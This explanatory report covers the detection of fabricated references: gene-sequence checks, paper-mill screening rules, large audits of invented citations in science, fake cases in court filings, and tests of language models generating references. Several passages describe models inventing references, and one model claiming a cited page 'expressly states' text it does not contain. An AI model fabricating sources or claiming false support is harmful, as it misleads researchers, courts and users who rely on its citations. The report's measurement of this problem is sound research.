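The closest forerunner of the citation lookup comes from genetics. To learn what a gene does, researchers often suppress it with a short piece of RNA whose sequence matches the gene. They compare the result with a control, a piece of RNA that should match no gene. In their papers, they print these sequences as strings of letters and state what each one is for. Readers can't tell by eye which gene a string belongs to, but they can use blastn, a free search program, to compare it with databases of known sequences.

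*Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé, Grima and colleagues, 2019) describes Seek & Blastn, a tool that automates the check. It extracts each sequence from a paper, along with the claim that the sequence targets a gene or nothing, then runs the sequence through blastn and flags any result that contradicts the claim. A person verifies the flags and checks whether the gene is the right one.

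The team tested the tool on 48 suspiciously similar papers about suppressing single genes, 38 of which were already known to contain wrong sequences. Of its 39 flags on sequences it had extracted correctly, 38 were right. In 155 other papers, only 31 of 79 such flags were right. The developers had used the 48 papers to improve the tool, which explains part of the difference. Errors were also rarer in the other papers, which by itself lowers the share of flags that are right.

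For *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) used a tool to screen more than 11,700 papers. It flagged 3,423, and manual checks confirmed wrong sequences in 712 of those (21%).

The 712 papers contained 1,535 wrong sequences. In 416 cases, the authors said that a sequence targeted a gene, but it had no clear target, which resembles citing a paper that does not exist. In 1,030 cases, the sequence matched something other than the stated target, which is more like citing a real paper for a claim it does not contain. The other 89 were supposed controls that did match a gene. A mismatched target takes little more work to find than a missing one, because the database entry names the gene. With citations, checking that a paper supports a claim takes considerably more work than checking that the paper exists.

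A laboratory can mix up sequences by accident, so a wrong sequence does not prove that the experiment never happened. Repeated use of the same wrong sequence is stronger evidence of fabrication. Among 75 problematic papers on single genes, 31 used the same "control" sequence, or a close variant, although a control should not match any gene and this one matches TPD52L2. Some papers used one sequence both to suppress a gene and as the control, and reported different results for the two uses, which is impossible. Park and colleagues suspect that paper mills reuse material across manuscripts without understanding it.

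### Paper mills and red flags

In 2022 a company in Guangzhou wrote to Bernhard Sabel, who edits a biomedical journal, and offered to pay for each of its articles that he published. The payment would be $1,000 times the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. Sabel pretended to be interested and asked for references, and the company sent 98 papers it had helped publish.

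Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, then developed a rule for spotting such papers without reading them. A paper gets one point if the corresponding author uses a private email address, one if an author is affiliated with a hospital, one if the country is among seven with many paper-mill retractions, and one if the institution has published 200 papers or fewer. It loses a point if it has no co-authors or more than 15, and another if the institution has published over 1,000 papers. The rule flags any paper with more than two points.

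The rule flagged 94% of 400 known fakes and 11.5% of 400 papers presumed genuine. Applied to 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. If $p$ is the true share of fakes, the flags must consist of 94% of the fakes and 11.5% of everything else:

$$0.163 = 0.94\,p + 0.115\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{0.163-0.115}{0.94-0.115} \approx 0.058$$

Sabel and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers are fake, or about 107,800 papers in 2023. By that estimate, only about a third of the flagged papers are fake. An honest doctor at a small Chinese hospital who uses a private email address scores four points.

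Most of the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate would change the estimate a lot. If the rate in 2023 were 14% instead of 11.5%, the estimate would drop to 2.9%. The team measured the rate on papers from 2000 and 2010, and it seems to change over time. A simpler version of the rule, based on private email addresses and hospitals, flagged 1% of the papers from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010. Some of that rise may come from undetected fakes, and some may come from honest hospital doctors publishing more.

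Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number presumed genuine. The model flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers. The researchers calculate that if a tenth of the literature came from paper mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong.

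The model flagged 36% of the papers from China, but it may simply have learned how Chinese researchers write English. The test results don't rule this out. Scancar and colleagues were somewhat reassured that false alarms were rare, but the genuine papers came mostly from Nordic institutions, Taiwan and four elite journals, so the tests could hardly reveal a bias against ordinary Chinese papers. They were also reassured that 90% of the missed paper-mill papers were Chinese, but about nine in ten of all the paper-mill papers in the tests were probably Chinese, since 47% of all the test papers were Chinese and few of the genuine ones can have been.

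### From a flag to a retraction

After a program flags a paper, a person reads it and decides whether the problem is real. Investigators then usually describe the problem on PubPeer or write to the journal. The publisher investigates and may correct the paper, attach an expression of concern or retract it.

A paper in Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* used "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance" and "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure". Sage retracted it seven months after Cabanac flagged it on PubPeer, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs*. Cabanac says authors often defend such phrases as a matter of style.

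Most flagged papers have not been retracted. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that publishers had retracted 2,900 of more than 18,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases, or about 16%. Park and colleagues, who studied wrong gene sequences, found a retraction, correction or expression of concern on 13 of the 75 problematic single-gene papers, but on only 2 of the 82 papers in two other groups. Investigators had already reported many of the single-gene papers, which may explain the difference. Sabel's estimate of the number of fake papers in 2023 is 19 times the number of biomedical retractions that year.

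When publishers do act, they sometimes retract thousands of papers at once. Scancar and colleagues note that Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers over two years after buying Hindawi, and closed 19 journals. The number of retractions in a given year therefore reflects publishers' decisions more than how much fabrication took place.

Screening papers before publication is attractive because, as Sabel and colleagues point out, authors have to show at that stage that their work is trustworthy, whereas after publication the publisher has to show that it is not. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley among the publishers that use its search terms or results. Three journals are trying out Scancar's model on submissions, and their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone.

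### How fabricators adapted

Tortured phrases first appeared because fabricators were disguising copied text to get past plagiarism software. Cabanac and colleagues feared in 2021 that screening for the phrases would start another arms race. Sage later blamed a large language model for the odd wording in a paper it retracted, and had to correct the retraction notice after Cabanac objected. The paper was older than ChatGPT, and Cabanac had been unable to get language models to produce tortured phrases. Fabricators who switch from paraphrasing software to a chatbot can therefore keep disguising copied text without leaving these phrases behind.

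The evidence that fabricators switched to chatbots on a large scale is indirect. Among Hindawi's articles, Clausse and colleagues found the most flags in 2020–2022, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But Wiley was closing Hindawi journals soon afterwards, which would also have reduced the number of flags. In cancer research, Scancar's flags rose exponentially until 2022 and then declined slightly. The researchers suggest that publishers' countermeasures may have worked, that paper mills may have used AI to move to new templates, or that the database had not yet listed all the recent papers. Flags would drop whether fabricators had stopped or had only learned to write better. The wording typical of chatbots also changes. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became rarer in abstracts soon after researchers had named it as a sign of ChatGPT.

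Scancar's team tries to slow the process by not telling authors that the model has flagged their paper. The Problematic Paper Screener's search terms, by contrast, are public, so any publisher can use them and any reader can check a flag, but paper mills can also use them to avoid being flagged. Sabel's rule is also public, and a fabricator could lower a paper's score by using an institutional email address.

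Paper mills could also run blastn before submitting a manuscript, but to pass the check they would have to print sequences that match the genes they name. The experiments might still be invented, but the sequences would be correctly identified. Reference lists can be checked in the same way, and some spun papers would have failed a citation lookup years before chatbots were a possible cause. One article that *Microprocessors and Microsystems* put online in November 2020 cites several works that Cabanac and colleagues could not identify. One of these works is credited to "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", apparently because the spinning software replaced a surname with synonyms.

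## How many citations in published papers point to nothing?

In 2026 two research teams each looked up the references in about 2.5 million papers and reported very different numbers of invented ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, in a research letter in *The Lancet*, identified 4,046 in biomedical papers from just over three years. Both teams covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, where Zhao's rate per reference was about 65 times Topaz's. The teams measured different periods and looked at different references, which together could explain the whole gap.

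### Looking up 111 million references

Three of Zhao's four collections are preprint servers, where authors post manuscripts before peer review. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) supplied 44.1 million references, SSRN (social sciences and law) 26.8 million and bioRxiv (biology) 21.2 million. The fourth collection, PubMed Central, supplied 19.2 million from a random 10% sample of its recent papers, of which the team kept only articles from peer-reviewed venues. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, a period that begins nearly three years before ChatGPT's release.

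The pipeline compares titles only. It drops the 18.2% of references that have no title, which is a normal way to cite in some fields. It then searches for each title in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and retrieves the 20 most similar records. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, list three ways for a record to count as a match:

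- The two titles differ by at most three single-character edits.
- The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, and the shorter one has at least ten characters.
- The number of inserted and deleted characters is at most a tenth of the two titles' combined length. Two titles of 60 characters each may therefore differ by 12.

These rules are generous. An invented title that merely adds a subtitle to a real one counts as found.

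The first search found no match for 4.9% of the references. The researchers checked unmatched references by hand and found two common innocent causes. Some references pointed to news articles or reports that scholarly indexes do not list, and others had titles that the software had extracted incorrectly. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. They also used it to extract the titles again, and a new search lowered the share to 1.54%, or roughly 1.4 million references.

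The team then searched for these in Google Scholar, which covers more than the open databases. Google Scholar also lists some non-existent papers that others have cited, so the pipeline accepts a work without its own record only if at least three other works cite or mention it.

### From unmatched references to invented ones

Some of the references left at the end are still real, so the team compared the unmatched rate with the baseline from before ChatGPT.

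Let $h_t$ be the share of references in month $t$ that are invented. Let $b$ be the share of real references that the pipeline fails to match, and $d$ the share of invented references that it fails to match. The unmatched rate is then

$$u_t = d\,h_t + b\,(1-h_t)$$

If nobody invented references before ChatGPT, the unmatched rate in that period, $u_0$, equals $b$. Solving for $h_t$ gives

$$h_t = \frac{u_t-u_0}{d-u_0} \approx u_t-u_0$$

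The approximation holds if the pipeline rarely matches an invented title ($d$ close to 1) and rarely misses a real one ($u_0$ close to 0). If it matches some invented titles, $u_t-u_0$ is too low, so loose matching rules make the estimate conservative. Any invented citations from before ChatGPT, such as those in spun articles, raise the baseline, which also lowers the estimate.

A plain subtraction would go wrong if scientists had started to cite more works from obscure journals, which are harder to find. The team therefore used a regression:

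$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \varepsilon_t + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

Here $U_{ijt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in venue $j$, has no match, and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_j$ accounts for each venue's usual failure rate, and $\eta_{ijt}$ is the remaining error. The estimate of $h_t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the change in the unmatched rate since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

The estimate still relies on a stable baseline, which the team tested by hand. The method predicts that a share $\varepsilon_t/(\varepsilon_t+u_0)$ of the unmatched references are invented. If the excess $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.4% and the baseline $u_0$ is 0.2%, for example, that share is two-thirds. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the predicted share fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students'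 result. With 100 references, the interval can be almost 20 percentage points wide, so the test would have exposed a large drift in the baseline but could have missed a small one.

Many unmatched references in PubMed Central cited non-English journals, so the team excluded references to any venue that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This rule removes false alarms, but it also removes references to journals that a model has made up. The invented Marwick and Oyelade paper on back pain would not have been counted, because the *Journal of Applied Spinal Care* does not exist.

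### The rates in August 2025

The table shows the estimates for the last month of data. Dividing each monthly count by its rate gives the number of references it is based on.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month | References implied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 228,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
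| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3,000,000 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, though it also has by far the fewest references. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total, and its count must be scaled up from a sample that averages only about 280,000 references a month.

The researchers estimated the total for 2025 by fitting an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts and projecting the months after August. The total of 146,932 is therefore partly a forecast, and "about 150,000" would better reflect its precision. The total covers only four collections, and the matching rules bias it downwards.

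The rate of unmatched citations rose most steeply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Scientists had already started using chatbots to help them write in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise may reflect newer tools that search the web and compile citations automatically.

### Which papers contain them

The invented references are mostly spread thinly across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few with almost entirely fictitious bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The pattern fits authors who ask a chatbot for a few references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and add them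 to references they found themselves.

The link with AI writing is more direct evidence that chatbots are a major cause. The team ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 127,182 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-written abstracts had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields, and another detection method gave 0.36. The relationship also holds for individual papers, which makes it harder to attribute to differences between fields.

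On arXiv, the last authors (in many fields the senior ones) on papers with unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers without unmatched references. In PubMed Central the difference was 27%. People working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of unmatched references. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

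The names in the invented references are less likely than names in real references to belong to anyone with a publication record. Those that do match real researchers tend to match prominent ones, who have on average 69% more publications than the people named in comparable real references.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao's team obtained the references of 30,981 manuscripts that they had turned down. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, since most submissions do. Moderators were looking for other problems and often do not read the reference list, though arXiv has since proposed bans for authors who submit fabricated references.

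To test whether journals correct invented references, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The comparison covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it would not show whether reviewers also rejected many papers with invented references.

Rates of citations that point to nothing were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by citation impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. In between, they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

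### The audit in *The Lancet*

Topaz's team classified references one at a time. Its system scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references in all. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), it kept only the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed index. (Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the condition as a DOI or a PubMed identifier.)

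CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the system checked references. It retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. Filters then removed mismatches that were likely false alarms, such as those caused by abbreviated titles. The system searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an error if the paper existed under a different identifier.

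The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The team estimated the system's precision at 91%, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were not fabricated. Removing them would hardly change the overall count, but it could change the trend. If these false alarms were spread evenly over the period, they would amount to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, more than a third of the 2023 figure. Subtracting that rate from the 2023 and late 2025 figures would raise the reported increase from twelvefold to about twentyfold.

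Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. But reviews usually cite far more works, so a single reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated. In one paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. All 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

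The team did not determine who or what invented the references. It considered chatbots, paper mills and deliberate misconduct, and found some signs of paper mills. Two people were the core co-authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

Topaz and colleagues, like Zhao's team, found the sharpest increase in mid-2024. They offer publication delays as an explanation, since a paper drafted with a chatbot in 2023 might take 100 to 200 days to appear. Delays can explain only part of this timing, because preprints appear almost at once and show the same timing.

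Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. In the article, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane said that the letter describing the audit left out considerable detail about its methods, although the team had validated the system on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. His objection concerns how much harm the fabricated references do and does not affect the count.

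### Why the two rates differ

Over its whole period, the Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, which is 0.0042%, or one in 24,000. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is 0.27%, or one in 370.

Part of the difference comes from the dates. The Lancet figure averages over three years, including 2023, when fabrications were rare. For the last quarter of 2025 the audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, the rate is

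$$\frac{51.3}{10{,}000 \times 39.3} \approx 0.013\%$$

The gap shrinks from about 65 times to about 20 times.

Most of the rest probably arises because the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier, either supplied by a chatbot or attached later by software. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that publishers or PubMed Central add most of these identifiers automatically. If so, the audit caught mainly invented references that software had wrongly matched to real papers.

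The excluded references could plausibly contain enough fabrications to explain the difference between the two results. Of 10,000 references from late 2025, about 7,730 carry an identifier, and at a rate of 0.013% the audit would find one fabrication among them. At Zhao's rate, 27 of all 10,000 would be fabricated. The two results agree if 26 of the 2,270 excluded references, or a little over 1%, are fabricated.

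*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) notes that the Lancet team did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the filters threw out. Low recall surely widened the gap, but recall would have to be about 5% to explain a factor of 20 by itself. The rules for Google Scholar may matter too. An invented reference that already has an entry there could pass the Lancet audit as real, whereas Zhao's pipeline requires at least three mentions.

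The gap is smaller for affected papers than for individual references. In Zhao's PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the Lancet audit found fabrications in 0.22% of papers from 2025. The first figure is six or seven times the second, though this is only a rough comparison because the periods differ. One would expect a smaller gap for papers if a typical affected paper contained several invented references and only one or two of them carried an identifier. The Lancet team's finding that 91% of affected papers had just one or two fabrications would then partly reflect what the audit could detect.

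Zhao's estimate is the better guide to the number of invented references, because it does not exclude the references most likely to be false. But it does not identify which references are invented, so a publisher that wants to correct its papers needs a list like Topaz's, and would have to check every entry.

### Both methods on the same papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) makes it possible to compare the two approaches without the problem of identifiers. The researchers examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language technology, including workshops. They considered only citations that mentioned one of these conferences, a related one or arXiv, all of which have good registries. They flagged a citation as possibly invented if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar to the cited one. They checked flagged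 citations by hand in all 2,950 papers that had any, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one invented citation.

Invented citations were confirmed in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of all papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59% between those years. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, it was 3.7%.

With 2024 as the baseline, the excess method gives an increase of 3.8 percentage points on the same data, since the share of papers with at least one candidate rose from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025. The hand check found an increase of 2.3 points. Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true figure may lie in between. The two methods differ by a factor of less than two on the same references, which suggests that the choice of method contributes little to the gap between the large audits.

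The study also found that papers with more candidates were more likely to contain a confirmed invention. The share was 5% for papers with one candidate, 41% for those with three, 61% for those with four and 100% for those with nine or more. Parsing errors tend to affect isolated references, so several failures in one list are a much stronger sign of invention than a single failure.

### Errors that predate chatbots

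The baseline rate of hallucinated references in computing education seems to be close to zero. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) checked 113,588 references from papers published in the field since 2021. Automatic matching and a first round of reading left 464 suspicious references. After repeated searches, the team classed 30 of these as hallucinated, spread over 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one.

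Most of the suspicious references had innocent explanations. The team read 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record, and in 229 of them the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. The count of 30 is a minimum, because the team followed up the references the program could not match only if they seemed to cite a computing-education venue. This left nearly two-thirds of the full set unchecked.

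Of the 30 hallucinated references, 17 combined the title of a real paper with invented authors. Zhao's pipeline compares only titles and would have accepted all 17. Denny's team deliberately looked for mismatched authors, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. Even so, Zhao's estimate probably misses many such references.

In other fields, references that nobody can trace were fairly common before chatbots. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people who checked these by hand over about a month confirmed 739 as invalid, meaning that the work was untraceable or its title badly wrong. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid citation. In 2025 the share was 1.61%, about 0.7 percentage points above the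 earlier average.

One of the older errors shows how such references spread. Sixteen papers cite a machine-learning method called AugMix under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Invented papers can spread in the same way. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference, which other papers cite. In Xu's survey of researchers, 41.5% said they paste in ready-made citation records without checking them. An author can therefore cite an invented paper without using a chatbot, and one paper invented by a model may account for several of the references an audit counts.

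### Results from other conferences

Audits of single conferences report much higher shares of affected papers than the Lancet audit does. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, ran on papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Papers examined | Share with at least one confirmed case | What counted |
|---|---:|---|
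| EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | No such paper, or two or more details wrong |
| Computing-education symposium 2026 | 2.3% | Demonstrably false details |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% | Untraceable work or badly wrong title |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | Probable hallucination, confirmed by GPTZero's staff |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | 0.36% | No such title, among references with an identifier |

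The definitions differ too much to rank the fields, but the higher figures for computing fit Zhao's finding that computer science and the social sciences have the highest rates.

Conference organisers have begun to run such checks themselves. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions. Russinovich (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the computing cost of scanning one conference at about $0.04 per paper and released the program, RefChecker, for others to use.

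Checking the results takes far more work. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four similar programs on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, a program by Sakai and colleagues, raised fewer false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the faulty references. The test used only three documents, and many of the false alarms occurred because the programs had trouble extracting references from PDF files.

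## Can court citations and chatbot references be checked in the same way?

Anyone can look up a court decision much as they would a scientific paper. The citation "322 Neb. 892", for example, points to page 892 in volume 322 of Nebraska's published decisions, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check it. A reference in a chatbot's answer needs the same kind of lookup, but no author has checked or edited it first, and usually only the user sees it. Courts therefore produce a growing list of failures without the total needed to calculate an error rate, while most figures for chatbots come from tests that researchers set up.

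### Fake cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, now includes this case and many others.

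Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, adds a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough. In most entries, he sorts the problems into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources. The *Mata* entry lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A few entries don't involve citations, such as one about a fable that a Brazilian lawyer wrote with ChatGPT and filed with an electoral court.

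The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. It grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

We can't tell from these numbers how often filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The count of failures is also incomplete, because a case is listed only if someone notices the fake citation, the court discusses it, and Charlotin hears about the decision. Opposing lawyers don't always notice. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court refused to award them money partly because they had not alerted it to the fabricated citations. The list could be growing because people file more fake citations, because courts look for them more carefully,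 or both.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may be more likely to cite invented court decisions because no lawyer has reviewed the text, but comparing their rate with that of lawyers would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

The cause is sometimes uncertain as well. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. According to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a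 British list that reached 100 cases in October openly combines suspected and confirmed cases.

An auditor could measure the rate of citation errors by drawing filings at random and looking up every citation, as Zhenyue Zhao's team did with scientific papers. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. That rate would include mistakes people made without AI, so the auditor would also need pre-2023 filings as a baseline.

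### Real cases that do not support the argument

Looking up a citation can show that a case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models could do the support check. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Verma treated the original citations as correct and created wrong ones in three ways:

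- **Easy:** replace the case with one from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** replace it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. (The briefs lacked the text needed for this.)
- **Hard:** keep the case but change the page, for instance from "500 U.S. at 105" to "500 U.S. at 112".

Each model read the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then answered yes or no when asked whether the source supported the claim. The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the easy errors and 74–93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37–61% of the hard errors in opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs.

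Some models caught more of the hard errors only because they flagged more citations overall. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of these errors but also flagged 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the errors and flagged only 4% of the correct citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% and flagged 13%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 would find 30 of them and raise 124 false alarms, for a precision of 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 would find 18 and raise 39 false alarms, for a precision of 32%.

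The mistakes often came with invented evidence. In one securities case, Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a sentence to the page that does not appear there. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included a similar false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. In 92% of the misses where the filing quoted the case word for word, the quotation was not on the cited page, so a plain text search would have exposed most of those errors.

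With a stricter prompt to look for the quoted words and not accept a page merely because it was on the right topic, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the hard errors in opinions, but false alarms also rose by 1 to 25 points. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with the labels 84–88% of the time, so some of the altered citations may still support the claim. More recent models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model's "yes" is weak evidence that a page supports a claim.

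### References straight from the model

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what models produce before anyone edits it. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. They ran the models without web search in April and July 2026 and looked for every title in four indexes.

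The models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. Among the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.8 (10.2%) and highest for Ministral 3B, a small model (98.4%).

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did give one, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, which is 10.2% of all its responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time. Which model did better depends on how one counts refusals. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabricated one from a published paper, so there was no correct original to find. Declining was a reasonable answer in those cases, although the scoring also accepted any real paper.

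For those 50 passages, the models mostly made up new references rather than repeating the published fabrications, which they may have learned in training. The titles they produced had little in common with the published ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even references to real papers were often wrong. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and it gave an identifier that led to that paper. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. But Sonnet 4.5 named the authors correctly in only 28.7% of those references, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

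### How prompting rules change the result

Developers and users often add rules to a prompt, and a rule can lower the quality of references without any visible sign. Zhao, Tang and Qian found that requiring publication years within a set range cut the confirmed share of Claude Sonnet's references by more than two-thirds. GPT-4o's share fell even more steeply, from 23.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all the references gave a year within the range, so the models followed the rule but invented papers to fit it.

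Another rule, similar to the policies of some commercial writing assistants, prohibited the models from claiming access to memorised training documents. It reduced the share of confirmed references only slightly, but the models also left out more DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, so more references were classed as "unresolved". When Zhao, Tang and Qian combined this rule with the date range and a request for a broad survey, they could confirm 10.6% of Claude Sonnet's references and 0.5% of GPT-4o's.

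Across the models and prompts, 36–61% of references were unresolved, so the fabrication rate depends heavily on how one treats them. If unresolved references were fabricated at the same rate as those in the researchers' hand-checked sample, 33–75% of all references were fabricated, depending on the model and prompt.

### When the lookup itself fails

A lookup can also fail because the database does not respond. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) counted these cases separately in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. They called a citation "verified" if PubMed or Crossref returned a record, "non-retrievable" if every search finished without finding one, and "not assessed" if a request failed. The verified shares below are 100% minus the shares in the other two categories.

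| Model | Verified | Non-retrievable | Not assessed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.4% | 15.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8% | 23.1% | 33.1% |
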